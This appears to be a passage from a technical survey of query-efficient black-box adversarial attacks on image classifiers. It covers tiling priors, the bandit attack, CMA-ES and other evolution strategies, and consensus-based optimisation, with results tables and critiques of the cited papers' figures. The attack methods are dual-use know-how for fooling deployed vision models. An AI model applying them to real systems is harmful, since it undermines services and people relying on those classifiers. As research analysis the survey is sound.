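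Pooling, which merges a small block of values into one, is the other common explanation for why neighbouring gradient values agree. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) studied why maps of the input gradient look noisy when researchers use them to explain a network's decisions. They found that max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in the block, makes the gradient rougher, while average pooling makes it smoother.

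The difference comes from how the gradient travels back through the layer. Suppose the merged value has a gradient of 4. Average pooling over a 2 × 2 block returns 1 to each of the four inputs, which agree perfectly (ρ = 1). Max-pooling returns 4 to the largest input and 0 to the others, so every product of two different entries is zero and ρ = 0. The sum is 4 in both cases. A tiled search would gain a factor of 2 from the first pattern and nothing from the second. (In a real network the pooling layers lie deeper, and the convolutions below them blur the pattern before it reaches the pixels.)

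In a ResNet-50, Muzellec and colleagues saw a checkerboard pattern in the gradient behind max-pooling layers, and the share of fine detail jumped at each of these layers. The same happened in an untrained network, so the cause is the architecture. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the fine detail. They found a similar pattern in VGG16. Large strides, where a filter skips pixels as it moves, also make the gradient rougher. Pooling alone is therefore a poor explanation for why neighbouring values agree, since in networks with max-pooling they agree despite it.

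The activation function matters too. Most convolutional networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so has a sharp corner. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how much this corner was rounded, using Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. Networks with rounder corners had less fine detail in their input gradients, on average over ten training runs for each dataset. The paper also proves a link between sharp changes in a network's output and fine detail in its gradient. The proof assumes that neighbouring input values are strongly correlated, as they are in photographs, so it doesn't show how much of the gradient's smoothness comes from the images.

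Muzellec and colleagues also removed the fine detail from the gradient and used what was left to predict how the network's output changes when the picture changes. The predictions were almost as good as with the full gradient, and better than with a gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient or noise. Averaging over tiles is a crude way of removing fine detail, so this result is encouraging for tiled attacks. The gradient is exact only for tiny changes, and its fine detail may be the first part to become inaccurate as the picture changes.

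### Vision transformers and adversarially trained networks

The direct measurements of agreement between neighbouring gradient values come from convolutional networks. The evidence for two other kinds of network that matter in practice is less direct.

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers by one linear map, and processes the lists together. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares gradient-based maps from ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and only the transformer's maps show a clear grid of patches. Pixels on either side of a patch border get their gradient through different patches, so there is less reason to expect their values to agree. Tiles 4 or 8 pixels wide would fit exactly inside the patches. A grid of 50 tiles per side on a 224-pixel picture would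 put many tiles across the borders, and might lose some of the gain there. How strongly the values agree inside a patch depends on the linear map.

Muzellec and colleagues got similar results on a vision transformer when they predicted its output from a gradient without fine detail. But filtering improved the transformer's explanation maps less than those of convolutional networks, and they suspect that another factor is involved in transformers.

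Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them, seems to make gradients more orderly. With an ordinary convolutional network, repeatedly changing a picture to raise the score of some label usually yields a grainy version of the original. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) describe in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* how the same procedure on an adversarially trained network gives pictures that resemble the chosen label. They also found this effect in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the picture. A gradient that produces recognisable shapes must have structure larger than a few pixels, so ρ should be higher and tiling should gain more. This is an inference from how the pictures look, but anyone who has the networks could easily measure ρ directly.

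Liu and colleagues cover both kinds of network, but with a different measure. They treated each colour channel of 1,000 pictures as a matrix and used singular value decomposition to split it into simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row. They then measured how much an attack changed the strength of each pattern. For ResNet-50, EfficientNet and a vision transformer, about 70% of the relative changes on ImageNet were close to zero, so the attack worked mainly through a few patterns. In an adversarially trained network, the changes clustered even more tightly around zero.

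Tiled perturbations have been called low-rank, but a low-rank pattern can still change sharply from one pixel to the next. A checkerboard of alternating +1s and −1s is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank 1, yet every 2 × 2 tile on it sums to zero. A gradient with this pattern would be easy to describe, but an attacker would gain nothing from using 2 × 2 tiles.

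## Tiling as prior knowledge in the bandit attack

*Prior Convictions* introduced tiles to black-box attacks as a form of prior knowledge, meaning something the attacker knows about the gradient before the first query. The paper argues that an attacker can hardly improve on NES without such knowledge. Ilyas and colleagues identify two kinds and build the bandit attack, which uses both.

### The argument for prior knowledge

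The argument starts by treating gradient estimation as linear regression. Each finite difference gives the slope of the loss along one chosen direction, which is one linear equation in the D unknown entries of g. With q directions as the rows of a matrix A, and the measured slopes in a list y, the attacker knows that

A g = y

Since q is much smaller than D, infinitely many gradients satisfy these equations. The attacker wants the unit vector with the largest expected inner product with g, because a small step along that vector is expected to raise the loss the most.

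Least squares chooses the shortest gradient that fits the measurements:

ĝ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

The least-squares estimate is the part of g that lies along the queried directions. *Prior Convictions* gives two theorems to show that it is the best choice. One proves that least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate when the measurements contain Gaussian noise. The proof applies only when q = D, because with fewer queries the estimate leaves out most of g and is biased.

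For small q, the paper relies on a result from *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators*. Meir shows that, among the solutions that fit the data exactly, the shortest has the smallest expected error. He assumes that the unknown vector is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, which represents knowing nothing about it. Without noise, the expected error is a share 1 − q/D of the squared length, so the estimate recovers the remaining q/D, as in the rule for random directions.

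*Improving Gradient Estimation in Evolutionary Strategies With Past Descent Directions* (Meier, Mujika and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler proof that needs no Gaussian assumption. It shows that no combination of the queried directions has a higher cosine similarity to g than the least-squares estimate. An attacker could still add a component outside those directions, but would have to guess its sign.

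The next premise is that NES nearly equals least squares. Up to scale, the NES estimate is Aᵀy, which leaves out the factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular and almost equally long, so with suitable scaling AAᵀ is close to the identity matrix and the missing factor hardly matters. *Prior Convictions* proves that, with probability at least 1 − p, the inner product of g with the least-squares estimate exceeds its inner product with the NES estimate by at most

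8 · √((2q/D) · log³((2q + 2)/p)) · ‖g‖²

times a factor very close to 1.

At the paper's own settings, this bound is too loose to show that the two estimates are close. For D = 300,000 and 100 queries, the number that its NES attack uses per step under ℓ∞, the paper evaluates the bound as 5/4 · ‖g‖², though the formula gives at least 2.5 · ‖g‖² with the natural logarithms that the proof requires. The difference can't exceed ‖g‖² in any case, because the least-squares inner product is at most ‖g‖² and the NES one is never negative. For the 10 queries per step used under ℓ2, the paper gives a bound of ½ · ‖g‖². The least-squares inner product then averages only 10/300,000 of ‖g‖², so the bound is 15,000 times that average.

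Much of the slack comes from one step in the proof, which bounds the squared length of y by D times its largest squared entry, although y has only q entries. Replacing D with q makes the bound 3,000 times tighter for 100 queries, but still not tight enough.

A standard result on Gaussian matrices from *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) implies that, for 100 directions in 300,000 dimensions, all the eigenvalues of AAᵀ lie between 0.953 and 1.048 with a probability of about 98%. The two inner products then differ by less than 5%, and the NES estimate's cosine similarity to g is at least 99.8% of the least-squares estimate's. The premise is therefore correct, although the bandit paper's own bound doesn't establish it.

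The argument applies when an attack estimates a single gradient from scratch and every direction is equally likely. It doesn't cover attacks that search for a perturbation without estimating a gradient.

### The time prior and the tile prior

The time prior is the knowledge that the gradient changes slowly along the path of the attack, so an attacker can reuse information from earlier steps. Ilyas and colleagues ran NES attacks on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures and found that the true gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Successive gradients were still correlated when each step had an ℓ2 length of 4, which is the limit many attacks set for the whole perturbation.

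The tile prior is the assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values within one gradient, which makes some gradient directions more likely than others. It works from the first query because it needs no record of earlier measurements, but the input must have a spatial layout. The time prior does need that record, though it doesn't depend on the input's layout.

Meier and colleagues analyse a method that makes it possible to work out what a cosine of 0.9 is worth. At each step, their method measures the slope along the previous estimate again and adds P new random directions. Suppose the previous estimate had a squared cosine similarity of c² to the old gradient. If the gradient turns in a random direction, about 0.9² = 81% of c² remains, and the new measurements add about P/D. The estimate stops improving when

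c² = 0.81c² + P/D

which gives c² ≈ 5.3 · P/D. Without memory, the same P directions would give P/D, so the memory makes each new direction about as useful as five. For 6-pixel tiles and a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the corresponding gain from tiling was 4.5. The two gains should multiply if successive tiled gradients are as similar as the full ones.

The time prior helps less when the attack takes longer steps. Cheng and colleagues prove, for smooth convex functions, that their guarantee for the previous direction vanishes when the step size is optimal. A well-chosen step goes about as far as is useful in one direction, leaving little slope in that direction for the next step. The prior therefore mainly helps an attacker whose steps are too short. In targeted attacks on 500 MNIST digits, halving the step size raised the median number of queries from 777 to 1,596 without the prior, but only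 from 484 to 572 with it.

### How the bandit attack works

The bandit attack is named after bandit optimization, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's result. In the attack, the action is a guess at the direction of the gradient, and the result is the slope of the loss along that guess. The image changes after every round, so the best guess changes too.

The attacker keeps the current guess in an array v, called the latent vector, and carries it from one step to the next. It starts at zero. Each round then goes as follows:

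1. Move the picture x a short way along v. Under ℓ2 the attacker scales v to unit length, and under ℓ∞ uses only its signs.
2. Draw a random Gaussian array u and query the classifier at x + σ(v + δu) and x + σ(v − δu), where σ and δ are small numbers.
3. Subtract the second loss from the first, divide by σδ and multiply u by the result. Call this update Δ.
4. Use Δ to change v, and start the next round.

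The two queries lie on opposite sides of x + σv. If the loss is nearly linear over that distance, the effect of v cancels and Δ is about 2(g · u)u, which is an NES estimate from a single pair of queries. (The paper's pseudocode subtracts the losses in the opposite order, which would make v point downhill if someone followed it literally.)

Under ℓ2, the attacker simply adds the update, with a learning rate r:

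v ← v + rΔ

The latent vector v is then a running total of rough NES estimates made at successive pictures. A single pair of queries gives very little information about the gradient, but the attack can still update the picture after every pair because v also contains the earlier measurements. With 10,000 queries, the bandit attack can take up to 5,000 steps, while NES, which uses 100 new queries for each step, can take 100. But the additive rule never removes old estimates, so v can keep pointing in a direction that no longer raises the loss. The method of Meier and colleagues avoids this by measuring the old direction again.

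Under ℓ∞, each entry of v has to stay between −1 and 1, and the attacker uses an exponentiated update. It converts an entry v to p = (v + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, multiplies p by exp(rΔ) and 1 − p by exp(−rΔ), and rescales the two so that they add up to 1 again. Converting back gives the new v. Repeating this from v = 0 has a simple result:

v = tanh(r × the sum of all updates so far)

The value of v is 0.46 when that product is 0.5, 0.76 when it is 1, and 0.995 when it is 3, so further evidence in the same direction changes v less and less. The sign of v matches that of the plain sum. The image update uses only these signs, so the exponentiated rule affects the attack only by changing where the next queries fall.

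With tiling, v is a small array of tile values. Before changing the image or sending queries, the attacker expands v to full image size by copying each value across its tile. The attacker then averages Δ over each tile to update v.

The pseudocode leaves unclear whether u has one random value per tile or one per pixel, and the choice matters a great deal. With one value per pixel, the queries respond mostly to fine detail that the averaging then discards, and this adds noise to the update. A calculation like the one for the gain from tiling shows that each direction is then worth

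(1 + (k² − 1)ρ)² / k²

untiled directions. For 6-pixel tiles and ρ = 0.1, this is 0.56, so the attack would do worse than without tiles. With one random value per tile, the figure is 4.5. Cheng, Dong and colleagues describe the attack in this better form, in which the attacker draws a small random array and enlarges it. Averaging Δ over the tiles then loses nothing.

### What tiling adds on Inception v3

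Ilyas and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 10,000 random ImageNet pictures, with up to 10,000 queries per picture and 6-pixel tiles. Perturbations were limited to 0.05 under ℓ∞ and 5 under ℓ2. They ran the bandit attack with the time prior alone and with tiling added, so comparing the two shows the effect of tiling. The last column of the table gives the average number of queries over all pictures, calculated from their results by counting each failure as 10,000 queries.

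| Limit | Attack | Failure rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandit, time prior | 11.6% | 1,781 | 2,734 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandit, time prior and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 1,526 |
| ℓ2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 5,367 |
| ℓ2 | Bandit, time prior | 30.4% | 2,690 | 4,912 |
| ℓ2 | Bandit, time prior and tiles | 15.5% | 1,858 | 3,120 |

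Under ℓ∞, tiling cut the bandit attack's failure rate by more than half and its average number of queries over all images by 44%. Under ℓ2, the time prior alone helped little, and most of the improvement over NES came when tiling was added. On the images that NES solved, tiling reduced the bandit attack's average from 1,214 queries to 703 under ℓ∞ and from 2,421 to 999 under ℓ2.

These savings are large but far smaller than the 36-fold reduction in the number of unknowns. They are also smaller than some of the ratios in the paper's text. According to the text, the full attack has six times fewer failures than NES under ℓ∞ and three times fewer under ℓ2, but the results in the table give ratios of 4.8 and 2.2. For the images that NES attacked successfully under ℓ2, the stated saving in queries is fivefold, but the reported averages give a ratio of 2.9.

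In another comparison, from the conference version of the paper, both bandit attacks ran until they had fooled the classifier on every image, so failures can't distort the averages. This comparison also used Inception v3, but with a different ℓ2 limit. The attack needed an average of 4,455 queries with the time prior alone and 2,297 with tiles as well, a reduction of almost half.

The preprint and the conference version report identical results for the ℓ∞ experiment but list different values for the image's step size (0.01 and 0.005), δ (1.0 and 0.01) and σ (0.1 and 0.01), which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

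### CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 and VGG16

On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues compared NES with the full bandit attack under the same ℓ∞ limit, using 1,000 images and 10-pixel tiles. With the bandit attack, the failure rate fell from 22% to 0.6% on Inception v3, from 31% to 12% on ResNet-50 and from 27% to 18% on VGG16.

The striking result for Inception v3 comes from a set-up that favours tiles. All three networks take ImageNet-sized images, so the experiment enlarged the 32-pixel pictures to 299 pixels for Inception v3 and to 224 for the other two. At 299 pixels, each original pixel covers a square about 9 pixels wide, which is almost the size of a tile. If the attack perturbed the enlarged pictures, as the tile length suggests, tiling mostly removed unknowns that the enlargement had created. The experiment did not include a run with the time prior alone, which would have shown how much of the improvement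 came from the tiles.

On ImageNet, the full attack had mixed results against the other two networks:

| Network | Limit | NES failure rate | Tiled bandit failure rate | NES queries, successes only | Tiled bandit queries, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 10.4% | 3.4% | 1,397 | 722 |
| VGG16 | ℓ∞ | 10.5% | 8.4% | 764 | 370 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 10.1% | 9.7% | 2,193 | 993 |
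| VGG16 | ℓ2 | 11.6% | 17.2% | 1,244 | 594 |

On VGG16 under ℓ2, the bandit attack failed on about 50% more images than NES, although the paper says that its method consistently outperforms NES. Its successful attacks took less than half as many queries as those of NES. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the two attacks average almost the same number of queries per image, 2,260 for NES and 2,212 for the bandit attack.

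The paper also reports an average of 1,219 queries for the bandit attack on the VGG16 pictures that NES solved. This average must include some pictures on which the bandit attack failed, because its successes averaged 594 queries and, given the two failure rates, the average over pictures that both attacks solved can't be higher than about 690.

Poor settings may explain the failures. Ilyas and colleagues tuned both attacks on Inception v3 and used the same settings for the other networks. The bandit attack has more settings than NES, so the change of network may harm it more. The network may also differ from the one in other papers, because the VGG16 option in *blackbox bandits*, the code published by Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry, uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network.

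*Prior Convictions* doesn't report results for the time prior alone on VGG-16, so it can't show whether the tiles caused the extra failures. A later test by Cheng, Dong and colleagues, on 1,000 pictures with a looser ℓ2 limit, suggests that they didn't. On VGG-16, NES succeeded on 98.7% of the pictures, the bandit attack with only the time prior on 94.0%, and the bandit attack with tiles as well on 94.9%. In an attack that resembles NES and has no memory, tiles raised the success rate from 99.8% to 100% and cut the average number of queries from 749 to 372.

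## Searching over tile values with evolution strategies

NES and the bandit attack estimate the gradient and then move the image along the estimate. An attacker can also search without estimating the gradient, by trying a perturbation, querying the classifier, and keeping the perturbation if the loss went up. Evolution strategies do this by drawing random candidates around the best perturbation so far, or around an average of several good ones, and using the results to decide where to draw next. (NES belongs to the same family, but attackers use it only to estimate gradients.) Meunier and colleagues combined several of these strategies with tiling.

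### Why direct search needs few unknowns

Part of the gain from tiling in gradient estimation carries over to evolution strategies. A small random step u changes the loss by about g · u, and for steps of equal length, this change is typically √(1 + (k² − 1)ρ) times larger with tiles than without. For tiles 6 pixels wide and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.1, so a candidate that raises the loss typically raises it about twice as much with tiling. Tiling does not make a candidate more likely to raise the loss.

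The other reason is the amount of computation the search itself takes. NES can work with any number of unknowns because it only has to draw random directions, weight them and add them up. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) draws its candidates from a Gaussian distribution and adjusts the distribution's shape during the search, so that it can take longer steps in promising directions and change related tiles together. A covariance matrix describes this shape and has n² entries for n unknowns. To draw candidates, the program has to factor the matrix, which takes work proportional to n³ with standard methods.

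| Search space on Inception v3 | Unknowns | Matrix entries | Memory at 8 bytes per entry | Work to factor, relative to 30 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel value | 268,203 | 71.9 billion | 575 GB | 980,000 |
| 50 tiles per side | 7,500 | 56 million | 450 MB | 21 |
| 30 tiles per side | 2,700 | 7.3 million | 58 MB | 1 |

With 50 tiles per side, the covariance matrix fits on a laptop, whereas without tiles it alone would fill the memory of a large server. Diagonal CMA-ES stores one variance for each unknown and no covariances, so the memory and computation it needs grow only in proportion to n.

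### Keeping the candidates within the limit

Evolution strategies normally search over all real numbers, but an ℓ∞ limit requires each tile value to stay between −ε and ε. Meunier and colleagues tried two ways to keep the values within these bounds.

The continuous version passes each unknown through the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes the real line into the range from −1 to 1. The attacker sends

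x + ε · U tanh(z)

and searches over z without any limit. An unknown of 1 becomes a tile value of 0.76ε, and an unknown of 3 becomes 0.995ε. The full value ε would need an infinite z. This matters because strong ℓ∞ perturbations tend to have most of their values at or near ±ε, so the search has to travel far from zero and benefits from long steps.

The discrete version allows only +ε and −ε and searches over the probabilities of the two signs. Each tile value has two parameters, a and b, and takes the value +ε with probability

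eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The program draws new signs for every query. If a = b, the sign is a coin toss, and if a exceeds b by 5, it is positive 99.3% of the time. Even if all 7,500 tile values are this close to certain, about 50 of them still come out with the unlikely sign in any one query, so the same parameters give a slightly different loss each time. Only the difference between a and b matters, and a version with one parameter per tile value gave comparable results. (The published formula minimises the expected loss, although an untargeted attack has to maximise it.)

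### The (1+1) strategy and CMA-ES

The simplest of the optimisers, the (1+1) evolution strategy, keeps one array of unknowns, m, and one step size, σ. In each round it adds σ times a random array to m to form a candidate, and makes one query. If the loss is at least as high as before, the candidate replaces m and σ doubles. Otherwise m stays the same and σ shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/4), about 1.19. Four failures undo the doubling from one success, so the step size settles where one candidate in five succeeds.

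The random array can come from a Gaussian distribution or from a Cauchy distribution, which produces very large values far more often. With σ = 1 and z = 0 at the start, a Cauchy draw puts about a fifth of the tile values within 0.5% of the limit, compared with about one in 370 for a Gaussian draw.

CMA-ES uses a group of candidates in each round:

1. Draw the candidates from a Gaussian cloud with centre m, step size σ and covariance matrix C, and query each of them.
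2. Rank them by loss and move m to a weighted average of the best ones.
3. Stretch C slightly in the directions of the successful candidates and of the recent movement of m.
4. Lengthen σ if successive movements of m point the same way, and shorten it if they cancel.

Both strategies use only the order of the losses. A rise in loss from 0.01 to 0.02 has the same effect as a rise from 1 to 5, whereas NES would give the second rise 400 times as much weight.

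### Results on Inception v3

Meunier and colleagues ran the optimisers with the default settings of Nevergrad, an open-source collection of gradient-free methods. Their untargeted attacks used 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet images and up to 10,000 queries per image. The targeted attacks used 1,000 images, random target labels and up to 100,000 queries. Both had a limit of ε = 0.05, and the tiled attacks in the table used 50 tiles per side. For comparison, they ran the tiled bandit attack and the parsimonious attack, a combinatorial search that starts with large squares and progressively splits them.

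The reported averages must leave out failures, because random search averaged only 527 queries despite failing on 62% of the images. The columns headed "all" are calculated from the reported results by counting each failure as using the full query budget.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Average queries, successes | Average queries, all | Targeted success | Average queries, successes | Average queries, all |
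|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, tiled | 95.1% | 995 | 1,436 | 92.5% | 25,341 | 30,940 |
| Parsimonious | 98.4% | 702 | 851 | 100% | 7,184 | 7,184 |
| Cauchy (1+1), tanh | 97.3% | 510 | 766 | 83.2% | 9,789 | 24,940 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, tanh | 98.7% | 623 | 745 | 94.0% | 6,768 | 12,360 |
| Full CMA-ES, tanh | 99.2% | 630 | 705 | 100% | 6,662 | 6,662 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, random signs | 97.4% | 485 | 732 | 64.2% | 8,957 | 41,550 |

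Of the four evolution strategies, full CMA-ES has the highest average query count on successful untargeted attacks but the lowest over all images. It clearly beat the bandit attack in both the untargeted and targeted settings, though its lead over the parsimonious attack is much smaller. That lead is 90 queries for untargeted attacks and 800 for targeted ones in the abstract, but only 72 and 522 according to the averages in the table.

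The ranking of the other three strategies depends heavily on the task. The random-sign version had the lowest median in the untargeted test, at 38 queries, compared with 259 for full CMA-ES and 249 for the bandit attack. But it failed on more than a third of the pictures in the targeted test. Meunier and colleagues argue that fast random exploration is enough for many untargeted attacks, while targeted ones need more precise adjustment. Much of the speed on easy pictures comes from the first few candidates, because randomly coloured tiles alone often change the label.

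At smaller limits, the advantage of evolution strategies over the parsimonious attack nearly disappears. With ε = 0.01, full CMA-ES succeeded on 80.4% of the pictures and the parsimonious attack on 80.3%, while the bandit attack reached 72.9%. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the parsimonious attack did slightly better, 42% against 40.2%.

The choice of loss made as much difference as the choice of optimiser. The results in the table use the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the right label. Meunier and colleagues repeated the untargeted attacks with a margin loss, the gap between the probability of the likeliest wrong label and that of the right one. They call the results comparable, but the success rate of the Cauchy (1+1) strategy rose from 97.3% to 98.8% and its average number of queries fell from 510 to 347. When failed attacks are included, the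 average fell from 766 to 463, which puts this strategy, the simplest, ahead of full CMA-ES at 548.

The covariance matrix is also probably not the reason full CMA-ES succeeds. For 7,500 unknowns, the matrix contains 28 million different numbers, and the attack has at most 10,000 losses from which to estimate them. The standard learning rate is of the order of 2/n², or about one part in 28 million per round, and 10,000 queries allow only a few hundred rounds. The cloud therefore probably stays almost round, and most of the success probably comes from averaging over good candidates and controlling the step size. Diagonal CMA-ES has fewer numbers to estimate and normally adapts them much faster, yet it succeeded less often. Running CMA-ES with a fixed round cloud would show whether the attack needs the full matrix, which takes a lot of computation.

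### Optimisers that failed despite tiling

Several other methods did badly on the same tiles. These are the untargeted results of Meunier and colleagues with 50 tiles per side and the tanh version:

| Optimiser | Success rate | Median queries, successes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (1+1) | 92.8% | 66 |
| Differential evolution | 76.0% | 149 |
| Random search | 38.2% | 5 |
| Powell's method | 7.3% | 4,076 |

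Powell's method adjusts the unknowns one direction at a time, starting with the individual coordinates. Each adjustment takes several queries, so 10,000 queries aren't enough to complete a first pass through 7,500 tile values. The method's early candidates also differ from the original picture in only a few tiles, which explains why it did worse than random search. With 30 tiles per side, its success rate doubled, but only to 14.4%.

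NEWUOA and COBYLA, two classical solvers that build a simple model of the loss and improve it, have a similar problem. To build the first model for n unknowns, COBYLA needs n + 1 queries and NEWUOA normally uses 2n + 1. With 7,500 unknowns, that is 7,501 and 15,001 queries before the search begins. Meunier and colleagues tried both solvers on a smaller set of pictures and report only that the results were very poor. Tiling reduces the number of unknowns by a factor of 36, which is enough for an evolution strategy but still leaves far too many for these solvers.

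Differential evolution has no such start-up overhead. It keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by adding the difference between two members to a third. Meunier and colleagues suspect that differential evolution and the Gaussian (1+1) strategy move too slowly towards the optimum, which the tanh places infinitely far away. The gap between 92.8% with Gaussian steps and 97.3% with Cauchy steps supports this for the (1+1) strategy.

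*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) tested seven optimisers without tiles, including a genetic algorithm and four versions of differential evolution. They attacked ResNet-18 by changing all 150,528 values of 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet pictures, and each run could use 500 candidates for up to 500 rounds. At ε = 0.01, none of the optimisers succeeded on any picture. At ε = 0.1, twice the usual limit, six of the seven succeeded on 50% to 60% of the pictures, but every success was already there at the first count, so the successes came from the random starting candidates and the search that followed added none. Adding a mild penalty on the size of the perturbation raised the genetic algorithm's success rate from 55% to 90%.

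With tiles, full CMA-ES succeeded on about 80% of the pictures at ε = 0.01, using at most 10,000 queries. But the network and the optimisers differ, and Zarzecki and Arabas's success rates on ImageNet are all multiples of 5%, which suggests they tested only about 20 pictures. The contrast is consistent with the argument for tiling, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to tiling.

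### Classical direct search with low-rank perturbations

Researchers at Université Paris Dauphine, where Meunier and Atif worked, are now trying to adapt more classical methods. In a March talk, *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks*, Royer (2026) notes that BOBYQA, a relative of NEWUOA, normally handles at most a few hundred unknowns. Ughi and colleagues had made it usable on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by having it work on random subsets of them.

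The Dauphine project, part of Bastien Cavarretta's doctoral thesis, uses direct search. The program tries steps of length α along a set of directions. If a step improves the objective by enough, the program takes it and doubles α; otherwise it halves α. With a fixed set of directions that covers the whole space, the guaranteed number of queries grows with n², where n is the number of unknowns. Searching in small random subspaces reduces this to n, but Royer concludes that even this isn't enough for adversarial attacks. Reducing the unknowns from 268,203 to 7,500 would lower the first bound by a factor of about 1,280 and the second by about 36.

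The project reduces the number of unknowns with low-rank perturbations instead of tiles. It writes the perturbation as a product of two thin matrices and searches over their entries. If each colour channel has its own pair, a rank-3 perturbation of a 32 × 32 picture has 576 unknowns. At rank 32 there are 6,144, twice the number of pixel values. Any perturbation with three tiles per side has a rank of at most 3 in each channel, but most rank-3 perturbations aren't tiled.

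Royer presented first results on 75 CIFAR-10 pictures and a WideResNet, with up to 30,720 queries per picture. The fixed set of directions did well at low rank, and the random subspaces did better as the rank increased. No method reached the chosen loss on much more than half of the pictures. The experiment did not include a tiled attack for comparison.

### Different optimisers on the same tiles

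Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, gave three evolution strategies the same search space, which separated the effect of the optimiser from that of the tiles. Each strategy searched over 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 tile values, and the program enlarged the 32 × 32 grid to 224 × 224 pixels, making each tile 7 pixels wide. The perturbation limit was ε = 0.05 and the query budget was 10,000.

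| Attack | Success, (1+1) | Success, NES | Success, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, untargeted | 69.5% | 86.9% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16, untargeted | 80.2% | 94.9% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 6.2% | 4.2% | 77.1% |

Using tiles isn't enough to make an attack effective, especially a targeted one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES did better because it used 25 candidates per round while the other two methods used one. Their version of NES is weak, since other NES attacks average over 50 or 100 queries before each step.

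The (1+1) strategy of Qiu and colleagues also did much worse than the Gaussian one of Meunier and colleagues, which succeeded on 92.8% of the pictures on Inception v3. This is possibly because Qiu and colleagues clip the tile values to the allowed range instead of using the tanh. They start from Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 1, of which 96% lie outside a limit of 0.05. If the search keeps the unclipped values, a tile value can fall from 0.8 to 0.1 without changing the picture, so the attacker learns little from many steps. Roith and colleagues describe the same problem. In their targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 without tiles, diagonal CMA-ES averaged 984 queries with clipping and 840 with the tanh.

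### Consensus-based optimisation

Roith and colleagues brought another method to tiled attacks. Consensus-based optimisation moves a group of candidates, or particles, towards a weighted average of their positions. On ImageNet each particle is an array of 50 × 50 × 3 tile values, and the average, called the consensus point, is

c = Σ xₙ exp(αL(xₙ)) / Σ exp(αL(xₙ))

where L(xₙ) is the loss that particle xₙ achieves. A larger α gives the best particles more of the weight. Each particle then moves towards c and receives random noise. In the attack's settings it overshoots c by 30% of the distance. The noise in each tile value is proportional to the particle's distance from c in that value, so the search keeps exploring the tiles on which the particles disagree and settles the others. The attack uses 50 particles but queries only 10 of them in each round.

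A variant of the method called consensus hopping is closely related to NES. It moves every particle exactly onto the consensus point, then adds noise of a fixed size. Roith and colleagues prove that, with very many particles and little noise, consensus hopping and NES both approximately follow the gradient. They also performed almost identically in untargeted attacks on Inception v3, where consensus hopping averaged 1,389.5 queries, NES averaged 1,388.4, and both failed on 1.6% of the pictures. The original method behaved differently because its particles stay spread out.

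The next table compares it with NES on the same tiles at ε = 0.05. The budget was 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, and the averages include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Failures, NES | Failures, consensus | Average, NES | Average, consensus | Median, NES | Median, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, untargeted | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1,388 | 417 | 1,072 | 120 |
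| ResNet-50, untargeted | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1,044 | 250 | 715 | 70 |
| VGG-16, untargeted | 0.1% | 0.01% | 729 | 140 | 154 | 10 |
| Inception v3, targeted | 1.7% | 3.5% | 10,164 | 14,478 | 7,651 | 7,800 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 0.8% | 0.9% | 5,931 | 6,321 | 5,305 | 3,730 |
| VGG-16, targeted | 0.1% | 0.2% | 4,662 | 3,591 | 4,234 | 2,239 |

Some of the advantage in untargeted attacks comes from how the search starts. Consensus-based optimisation begins with particles scattered over the allowed region and stops as soon as one of them fools the classifier. Its median on VGG-16 was 10 queries, so the first batch of random particles was enough for at least half of the pictures. NES starts at the original picture and takes small steps. It tests only its current position, using one extra query after every 50, so it needs at least 51 queries to succeed on any picture.

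Roith and colleagues also conclude that their method, consensus-based optimisation, works better than CMA-ES. But they used a margin loss for their method and took the CMA-ES results from Meunier and colleagues, who used the cross-entropy loss. Over all the pictures, consensus-based optimisation averaged 561 queries on Inception v3, about the same as full CMA-ES with a margin loss (548) and more than the Cauchy (1+1) strategy (463). Other settings differ too, so these numbers can't establish which method is best, but they give no reason to prefer consensus-based optimisation.

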